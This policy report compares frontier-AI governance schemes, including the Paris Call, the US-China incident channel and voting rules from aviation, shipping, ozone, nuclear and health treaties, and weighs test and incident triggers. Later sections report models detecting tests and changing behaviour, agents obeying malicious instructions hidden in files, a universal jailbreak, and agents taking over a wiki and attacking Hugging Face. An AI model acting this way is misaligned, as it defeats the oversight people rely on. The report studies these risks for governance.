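Lack of interest does not easily explain many of the absences. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, but his government did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom also took part but were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to bring AI to the G20, the group of the largest economies, when Britain chairs it in 2027. No EU official was on the list of participants, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, although the EU has the strongest powers over developers. The declaration remains open to new signatories, but Stanciuc listed the same six governments and ten companies a day later.

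The French and Canadian governments published slightly different versions of the text. In the French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian list does not include verification. The difference may be accidental, and neither version creates a duty to verify anything. But without verification, a commitment is only a promise and not a rule that others can rely on, so a government that did not want inspectors would have a reason to prefer the Canadian wording.

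The commitment to follow safety standards is also limited. In the Canadian text, the signatories promise strict compliance with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the promise adds little if the developer's home country has no mandatory standard for training a dangerous model. California's law could indirectly give the Call some force. If OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their Paris promises into their published safety frameworks, the state could enforce part of the Call, which the American government did not sign.

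### What the United States and China want

The United States opposes international authority over AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. The plan did favour cooperating with like-minded countries and countering Chinese influence in standards bodies. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

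China's stated position is more favourable. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated in September 2026 that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But the 2023 initiative also insists on respect for national sovereignty and on decisions by consensus, which would let China refuse any order it disliked. China risks little by supporting a UN institution on those terms while the United States is certain to oppose one.

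The two countries therefore differ less in practice than in their statements. Neither has offered to let an outside body stop one of its own companies. They have been willing to talk to each other, which gives each some influence over the other's developers without giving any to third countries.

### The incident channel and the November talks

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the AI dialogue. Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and endorsed regular talks and a channel for AI incidents.

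The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry announced an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is similar in substance but uses the name Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

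The US-China communication channel for AI incidents had no starting date, and the White House left open which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). These gaps matter because an AI agent's accidental attack on a foreign network can look like a deliberate attack by the agent's home country. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if officials on both sides know what happened.

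Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger for using the incident channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argued that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement. California's reports go to a state emergency office, while the Treasury leads the talks with China. A hotline between governments also cannot help until the company notices what its agents are doing.

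China seems to want more detailed rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out possible topics for the November talks: how to define a "major risk", which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen when a country fails to report one. The last item would come closest to a binding rule, but the commentary only describes what negotiators might discuss.

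On 10 November, Bessent expected a more limited exchange, in which the US and China would share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

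Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a notable change from September, when he had rejected guardrails. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

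It is less clear whether the promised dialogue took place, because public reports do not confirm that the two delegations met. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date of the dialogue as 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described it as planned for that month. The leaders touched on the same subject in Shenzhen, but their conversation was not the separate working session both governments had announced.

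Abiri's essay proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would matter in the test case, where the developer's rating might not count as an incident because nothing has escaped and nobody has attacked anyone. Washington would also hesitate to report the rating, because doing so would reveal to Beijing how far ahead the American company was. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Broader proposals for an agreement between the two countries would have to overcome the same distrust.

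### The arrangements against the five requirements

In the test case, the network of institutes could help most with the evidence, if the developer gave it the model. The convention could create legal duties for the countries that ratify it. The US-China dialogue brings together the governments of the developer and its rival. These strengths are hard to combine because China is outside both the network and the convention, and the country with the data centre is not in the dialogue.

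| Arrangement | Authority | Evidence | Decision rule | Checking | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process | Voluntary code | Companies' published answers | None | No audit by the OECD | Public criticism |
| AI summits | None | Depends on the host and invited experts | Governments choose whether to sign | No permanent staff | Public criticism |
| International Network | None over a model's release | Joint tests, if members can get the model | No agreed level for "unsafe" | Members can repeat tests | None |
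| Council of Europe convention | Duties for states that ratify, once in force | National risk assessments and reports | Conference can recommend; amendments need every party | National oversight bodies | No fixed penalties |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No reported power over developers | No reported right to information | No reported rule for AI safety orders | No reported inspections | No reported penalties |
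| Paris Call | Voluntary pledge | Public test results and incident reports | None | Outside evaluators and national authorities | None of its own |
| US-China channel and dialogue | None over companies | What each government chooses to share | Each government decides for itself | None agreed | None agreed |

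## How existing international bodies bind their members

The United States and China both accept binding international rules on ships, aircraft and chemicals, despite their distrust of each other on AI. They joined treaties that delegate authority to international bodies, and each treaty has its own rule for making decisions.

| Body | What it can decide | Votes needed | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|
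| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Council | Aviation standards | Two-thirds of the Council | Binds all except states that file a difference |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO), under the SOLAS ship safety convention | Technical safety rules | Two-thirds of those voting, then too few objections to block | Binds all except objectors |
| Parties to the Montreal Protocol | Faster cuts in listed ozone-depleting chemicals | Consensus, or a double majority | Binds every party |
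| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Board of Governors | Whether a state has broken its inspection agreement | Majority of those voting | Board demands a remedy and reports to the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons organisation, Executive Council | Whether to stop a challenge inspection | Three-quarters of all Council members | State must admit inspectors unless the Council stops them |
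| World Health Organization (WHO), Director-General | Whether an outbreak is an international emergency | One official, after expert advice | Recommendations are only advice |

### Aviation and shipping standards

ICAO sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and runways. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, a new standard needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council, or 24 of its 36 members. It then takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states register disapproval.

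A state that can't or won't comply with an ICAO standard may file a difference, a notice that its own rules depart from the standard. When ICAO's Council amends a standard, states have 60 days to do this. This makes the standards less binding than they appear, but a government that departs too far from them may keep its own airlines out of foreign airports. Other countries have to recognise a state's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if they meet the minimum standards.

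Shipping rules used to take effect only after two-thirds of governments had formally accepted them, a procedure called express acceptance. IMO's *Conventions* reports that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea, received enough acceptances. Amendments could fail even if no government opposed them, because not replying had the same effect as refusing.

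The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, by which a new rule binds every member that does not object in time. The treaty text in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* sets out the procedure:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before a committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the governments present and voting, with at least a third of all the convention's members present.
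3. Governments then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee sets one.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors.

Whether silence counts as consent can decide whether a rule passes. Suppose 190 states receive a new rule, and 110 accept it, 20 object and 60 stay silent. Under express acceptance, the rule needs 127 acceptances and fails by 17. Under tacit acceptance with a one-third blocking share, stopping the rule takes 64 objections, so it passes and binds 170 states, including the 60 that never replied.

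The 20 objectors are not bound by the rule, but other governments may refuse to recognise the objectors' ships' safety certificates on that subject. To protect governments from surprises, tacit acceptance applies only to the technical annex, excluding its first chapter. Changes to that chapter or to the main treaty still need express acceptance by two-thirds of members.

The procedure is fast by treaty standards, but the shortest route from proposal to binding rule still takes two years (six months of notice, a year for objections and another six months), six times as long as the rival's delay in the test case. It could be used to keep testing standards up to date, but it is too slow for deciding whether to pause a particular training run.

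### A majority that binds the minority

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further than the shipping and aviation treaties, because a member can't opt out of some decisions it voted against. These decisions, called adjustments, can speed up or deepen cuts in chemicals the treaty already lists. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties voting.

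In a vote by 150 developing and 45 industrialised countries, a proposal backed by all the developing countries and 22 of the industrialised ones would fail despite having 88% of the votes, because it would need 23 from the industrialised group. Neither group can impose cuts on the other, and no single country has a veto. According to the text of the later amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the original treaty instead required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest consumers much more power.

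In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved industrialised countries' deadline for ending CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, from 2000 to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes these adjustments as binding on all parties. They took effect ten months later, in September 1993. The parties have reached their adjustments by consensus, so the majority rule has worked mainly as a threat that a government could be outvoted if it held out for too long.

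Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires a treaty amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Even an adjustment normally takes at least a year, because the treaty requires six months' notice before the meeting and normally allows another six months before the decision takes effect. A treaty on frontier AI with the same structure could list dangerous capabilities and let members tighten the rules for each one by vote, but covering an unlisted danger would require a new round of ratification.

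### Decisions about a single state

Standards apply to everyone, so governments can accept them without feeling accused. Inspecting a state, or finding that it has broken the rules, is more contentious.

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its 35-member Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting. Under the IAEA Statute, the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology get seats, but none has a veto. If inspectors find a breach, the Director General passes their report to the Board. If the Board confirms the breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also suspend nuclear assistance and ask for materials back, but this has little effect on a state that receives no assistance.

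Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Article IX lets any member demand such an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state can get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. The 41-member Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must decide within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote.

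The accused government can keep inspectors out only if three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31, vote to stop the inspection. If both of the states concerned sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to stop it. In the test case, a similar rule could get inspectors to the developer quickly, even if the United States and its allies objected.

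No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government that accuses another may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. A strong right of inspection does not help much if every government is afraid to use it first. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting the inspection agency's own staff start an inspection.

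At WHO, the Director-General decides whether to declare an international health emergency. The *International Health Regulations (2005)* require states to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be one. The Director-General then consults an expert committee and the affected state, but can declare an emergency without the agreement of either. In July 2022, the Director-General declared one over mpox although nine committee members were against it and six in favour.

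WHO can issue emergency recommendations very quickly. According to its *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025), the mpox committee met for five hours on 25 February 2025, and the Director-General accepted its advice that the emergency continued. WHO published new recommendations two days later. Such recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, so they can end without a vote.

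However, the regulations define the recommendations as "non-binding advice". The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* stresses that the 2024 amendments did not change this. States are legally required to warn WHO but not to follow its advice, which probably explains why they let one official decide so much.

### How easily a body can act

In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure of how easily a voting rule lets a group act. It is the fraction of all possible patterns of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. With n members, there are 2^n patterns, so if W of them pass, the measure is W / 2^n.

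If nobody abstains, the Security Council's 15 members can vote in 32,768 patterns. A resolution needs nine votes and can be vetoed by any permanent member, so it passes only if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. The elected members can vote in 1,024 patterns, of which 176 have fewer than four yes votes (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) and 848 have enough. The index, which is the share of all patterns that pass, is therefore 848 / 32,768, or 2.6%.

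| Voting rule | Patterns that pass | All patterns | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, with the veto | 848 | 32,768 | 2.6% |
| Same 15 members, nine votes, without the veto | 9,949 | 32,768 | 30.4% |
| Same 15 members, two-thirds, without the veto | 4,944 | 32,768 | 15.1% |
| Three powers, unanimity | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Three powers, majority | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| ICAO Council, 24 of 36 members | 2.24 billion | 68.7 billion | 3.3% |

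On this index, the Security Council could act almost 12 times as easily without the veto, even with the same members and nine-vote requirement. A group of three powers that requires unanimity also scores higher than the current Council, even though each of the three has a veto, because fewer governments have to agree. This is an argument for starting with a small group, but the index doesn't measure how much of the world the group's decisions would cover.

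The index is calculated as if every combination of votes were equally likely, but real governments negotiate before they vote, and allies tend to vote together. If votes were random, large majorities would be rare in big groups, which is why ICAO's Council scores only 3.3%. Yet the Council regularly adopts standards, because its members mostly want the same thing. The IAEA's Board scores 50% when all 35 members vote yes or no, but it can still take more than a year to act. The index is therefore most useful for comparing rules for the same group of members, and is a poor measure of their willingness to agree.

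The default outcome also matters. With 39 members of the chemical weapons council voting, it takes 31 votes to stop a challenge inspection, and only about one possible voting pattern in 6,800 would do so. If 31 votes were needed to approve the inspection instead, it would start equally rarely. If three AI powers had to agree unanimously to begin a pause, one voting pattern in eight would begin it. If the pause began automatically and all three had to agree to cancel it, seven patterns in eight would leave it in place.

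### Why governments gave up this control

Governments were more willing to delegate authority when the subject was narrow and technical. The IMO's committee can change the rules on lifeboats but can't decide which countries may own ships. The Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten limits on chemicals they have already agreed to control. In both cases, governments could estimate fairly well what they might later have to accept.

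Reciprocity also helped, because a country that accepts inspections or stricter rules gets the same from its neighbours and can often see whether they comply. A country that refuses faces consequences more from other members than from the organisation. For example, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) has no power to enforce its conventions, but a port can reject a ship's certificate.

The right to leave made the risk of being bound easier for governments to accept. Under the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974), a government can withdraw with a year's notice once the treaty has applied to it for five years. Members of the Montreal Protocol can withdraw on similar terms after four years. Some procedures also let a government reject one rule and stay in the treaty. Four states rejected the 2022 amendments to the health regulations, according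 to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), and the amendments took effect for the rest.

States probably accepted common standards in transport mainly because airlines and shipowners needed them. An airline can't fly abroad unless other countries let it land, and shipowners would find it expensive to meet different safety rules in every port. Substitutes made it cheaper to regulate chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and manufacturers that had invested in replacements gained from rules that also bound their competitors.

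Governments accepted nuclear and chemical inspections mainly because they feared their rivals' weapons more than they disliked inspectors, and because nuclear inspections came with access to civilian technology. Commercial need was a smaller factor. The five recognised nuclear powers also kept their weapons outside the inspections other states accepted. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China in the same way would miss the companies it most needs to cover.

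### When members stopped cooperating

Under tacit acceptance, silence counts as consent only after a rule has been adopted, so the procedure could not help a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. An IMO committee approved the plan in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. It would have amended the convention on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance. The United States opposed the plan and threatened countries that supported it with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties. When governments met in October to adopt it, they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. The majority required for adoption was the same as in April, but countries voting yes now risked American penalties. The United States would be at least as likely to apply this kind of pressure against a rule that restricted American AI companies.

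WHO's emergency power failed to produce a common response to COVID-19. WHO's expert committee was split when it first met, on 22 and 23 January 2020. A week later, the Director-General declared an emergency and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Many other countries also closed their borders. Each government decided on its own restrictions, some of which may have been wise.

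WHO also depended on China for evidence. An international team studying the virus's origins did not reach Wuhan until January 2021. An independent panel later recommended letting WHO investigate outbreak sites without restrictions, but the 2024 amendments did not grant this power, according to Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB*. The United States rejected those amendments in July 2025, a day before the deadline, and left WHO altogether in January 2026. The right to leave persuades governments to join, but it also lets the most powerful members leave when they dislike the result.

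The IAEA's Board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran had broken its nuclear inspection obligations. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained, according to MyJoyOnline. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. Since then, inspectors have had no access to key facilities, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. In June 2026, the Board called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

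The Board took 454 days to report the breach to the Security Council, doing so on 9 September 2026. The Statute requires such a report but sets no deadline, and the Board had left the timing to a separate resolution. That resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

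Russia and China voted against the IAEA Board's referral of Iran to the Security Council, and either can now veto action there. When the Board previously referred Iran, in February 2006, both supported the referral, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The voting rules were the same both times. War makes the recent case unusual, and no change to the Board's procedure would have protected inspectors from bombing. But a majority vote on a technical board achieves much less when enforcement depends on a second body whose members disagree.

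### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Some work on frontier AI is narrow enough to delegate. Governments could let an international body update testing methods, the format of incident reports and minimum rules for containment, much as the IMO updates ship safety rules. Developers that sell in several countries would save money if those countries all accepted the same test. Tacit acceptance suits this work because most governments have few AI specialists and would often fail to reply in time.

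An order to pause a training run is a different kind of decision because it applies to one company, may erase that company's lead over a foreign rival, and can affect military power. A government can't estimate in advance how much such orders might harm its interests, so it has good reason to keep a veto.

The United States and China could in principle accept reciprocal limits on frontier AI, but each would have difficulty checking whether the other complied. Port officials can board a ship to inspect it, but a training run looks much like other work in a data centre, at least from outside.

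It is easy to include a right to withdraw in an AI treaty but hard to choose the notice period. If a state could leave within a month, it could withdraw as soon as its own company came under restriction. A year's notice would bind it for longer than the rival's four-month delay in the test case, but would also make governments more reluctant to join. Letting states reject individual rules would allow them to escape restrictions even sooner, and the states most likely to reject a limit on training are those with the leading developers.

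The commercial need to accept common rules is also weaker in AI than in transport. An international flight has to land in another country, while an AI company can earn a great deal at home and serve foreign customers over the internet. Other governments could make access to a large market or to advanced chips conditional on following common rules, but the United States has considerable control over both.

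If an AI treaty copied the SOLAS tonnage clause but counted computing power instead of ships, the United States might be able to block a new rule alone. Counting only states would prevent this, but the United States might then lose its main reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's double majority is a better model. An AI treaty could require a majority of the countries that host frontier developers and a majority of all the others. Either group could then block a rule, but no single state could, as long as the first group had at least three members.

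## Turning test results and incidents into a common trigger

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and health officials can count cases of a disease, but frontier AI has no comparable unit of danger. Governments that agreed on a voting rule would therefore still have to agree on a trigger, meaning a measurement or an event that starts a decision.

In the test case, the developer controlled every step that led to the trigger. It chose to measure cyber skill, had its own staff run the tests with full access to the model, compared the results with its own threshold, and declared the threshold crossed. An international body would have to repeat or check each step, and its findings would depend heavily on how much access it had.

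The US government's testers have unusually good access. Developers often give them models with reduced safeguards or none, and they can work in classified settings, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, could not properly test the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards, in six hours, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. The institute's evidence therefore applied to a slightly different product from the one OpenAI released.

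### Compute, capability and incident triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a set number of FLOP | Large training runs, before they start | Small but dangerous models, and abilities added after training | Steadily, as training becomes more efficient |
| A dangerous capability | Models that show the ability in a test, whatever their size | Abilities that the tests don't cover or the model doesn't show | Quickly, as models outgrow the tests |
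| An incident | Failures nobody thought to test for | Dangers that have not yet caused an event, and events nobody reports | Slowly, though new kinds of failure may not fit the definition |

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows before a training run begins roughly how much computation it will use. The EU and California use such thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. Proposals for international limits go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which would prohibit training above a fixed limit, but those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under two of the four and would need a licence or monitoring under the other two.

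Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same danger. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising it over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, and one threshold can't do both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests letting regulators revise the threshold quickly and using capability tests to recalibrate it.

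Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A model can also do better by using more computation while it works on an answer, a stage engineers call inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing compute thresholds all count training compute and that none creates a duty based on inference. It concludes that the thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, which seems right. In the test case, a compute threshold would have flagged the run on its first day but given no particular reason to stop it.

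Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they become saturated over time, meaning that the best models all score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. In a 2025 exercise by the international network of AI institutes, two models with published weights solved only about a tenth of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking problems. By 2026, GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The models and tasks differ, so these results don't give a rate of progress, but governments would probably learn little about the strongest models of 2026 from a threshold based on the 2025 tests.

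Models can also learn a test's questions during training. To prevent this, Scale AI and the US government's testers kept the 600 questions of a new chemistry test out of AI developers' training data, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An international body would find secrecy harder, because questions shared with every member might leak, and members who couldn't see the questions would have to trust scores they could not reproduce.

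Models that can detect tests are a more serious problem. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) warned that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good result might then show only that the model behaves well during tests. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs of this, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

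### A joint test of AI agents

The institutes' 2025 exercise is the most detailed recent attempt at comparable evaluations across governments. Eight national institutes and the European Commission took part (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the participants gave two models tasks in English and eight other languages, with simulated tools such as email and file access. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or left out details the agent needed to act safely. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers checked those judgements.

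Model A, the larger of the two, behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14% to 35%. The AI judges' ratings differed from the human reviewers' in 15% to 41% of cases and were usually more lenient. In English alone, reviewers found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. Some of the failures on harmless tasks came from faulty tools or translations.

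The cybersecurity part of the exercise measured how results change with test conditions. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task and varied one condition at a time.

| Test and prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode, standard prompt | 67.5% | 56.5% |
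| Intercode, extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Intercode, step-by-step prompt with an example | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| Cybench, standard prompt | 10.5% | 8.2% |

The choice of test mattered far more than the prompt. Changing the prompt moved Intercode scores by up to six percentage points, which was not a significant effect in the exercise's statistical model. Making the models' answers more random lowered Model E's scores but not Model F's. Doubling the computing budget barely helped Model E, but this may not hold for stronger models. The network's later guidance cites British research in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks.

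The scoring method can matter even more. If a model has a chance q of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At q = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the model would pass as safe if testers used its average success rate per attempt, but not if they used its chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The second measure often suits cyber risk better, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

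The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since begun to standardise such choices. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to record their settings, keep practice questions separate from final ones and report uncertainty. The guidance does not cover tests of agents or attacks on safeguards. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about what the score means.

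### Why the same evidence leads to different decisions

GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse. Yet OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public, relying on safeguards, while Anthropic withheld Mythos. Governments can be just as inconsistent. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to hold back GPT-5.6 and approved early customers one by one, without a defined standard for what would make the model safe to release.

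Even a government with clear standards might decide differently from its neighbour. Suppose a state restricts a model when

p × L > c

where p is the chance of serious harm that the restriction would prevent, L is the loss the state counts, and c is what the restriction would cost it. The following figures are illustrative, in billions of dollars. Both states accept that p = 2%. The developer's host state would lose 1,000 in a disaster and 30 from the restriction. Its expected loss is 20, which is less than 30, so it permits the model. A second state, with no frontier developer, would lose 400 in a disaster but only 2 from the restriction. Its expected loss is 8, so it restricts the model.

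The host would restrict the model only if p were above 3%, while the second state would restrict it if p were above 0.5%. If they agree on a risk between those figures, they will still make opposite decisions. Better tests can settle a disagreement about p, but they can't remove this difference in interests.

If the host counted the second state's loss as well as its own, L would be 1,400 and the expected loss 28, still just below its cost of 30. With ten such states, L would rise to 5,000, the expected loss to 100, and c to 50. A host that cared equally about everyone would then restrict the model, and it would do so even if it gave foreigners' losses and costs only a little more than a sixth of the weight of its own.

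But if a rival company were about to release an equally dangerous model, restricting the first model might lower the risk by only half a percentage point. The expected benefit would then be 25, less than the total cost of 50. Even a completely unselfish host would permit the model unless the restriction also covered the rival.

### What counts as an incident

An incident trigger avoids some of these arguments about probability because something has already happened, but "incident" still has to be defined. The OECD's definition covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is similar but requires more severe harm in most of these categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026)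 found that both definitions require actual harm, while some public databases also accept near misses.

What counts as an incident affects what the public learns. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The company knew but did not disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI introduced its own broader disclosure scheme. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) reports that an event no longer has to harm anyone to qualify for disclosure. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the company's target times for publication.

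| Scheme | Does it require actual harm? | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Yes | None | Whoever adopts the form |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Yes | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
| California | Usually | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State authorities |
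| OpenAI's scheme | No | Target of 6 or 12 business days, with none for complex cases | The public |

In California, an incident can be reportable before anyone is hurt if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The forms also differ. The OECD's has 29 criteria, including how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and whether AI was the direct cause or only contributed. The European Commission first asks what went wrong and the likely cause, then requires a full explanation in a final report. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would require much more technical documentation and make reports compulsory for all incidents and near misses. The OECD's questions suit a cross-border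 attack by agents best, but the Commission's two stages are more realistic, because a victim such as Hugging Face may not know at first whose model attacked it.

A good form also doesn't help if nobody notices the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news reports, so it can't count an incident that a company keeps to itself.

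### Severity, near misses and confidentiality

Nuclear safety has a better system. Since 1990, the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency have used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as serious as the one below. Officials rate an event by the harm to people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and the failure of protective layers. An event that hurts nobody can still reach level 3 if almost no protection was left.

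The same approach would suit AI. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, but the test environment, the separation between agents and OpenAI's monitoring all failed. It would rank low on a scale based only on harm, but much higher on one that also counted failed protections. The nuclear scale is only a communication tool, though, and no level on it obliges a government to shut a reactor. A separate 1986 convention, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires states to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

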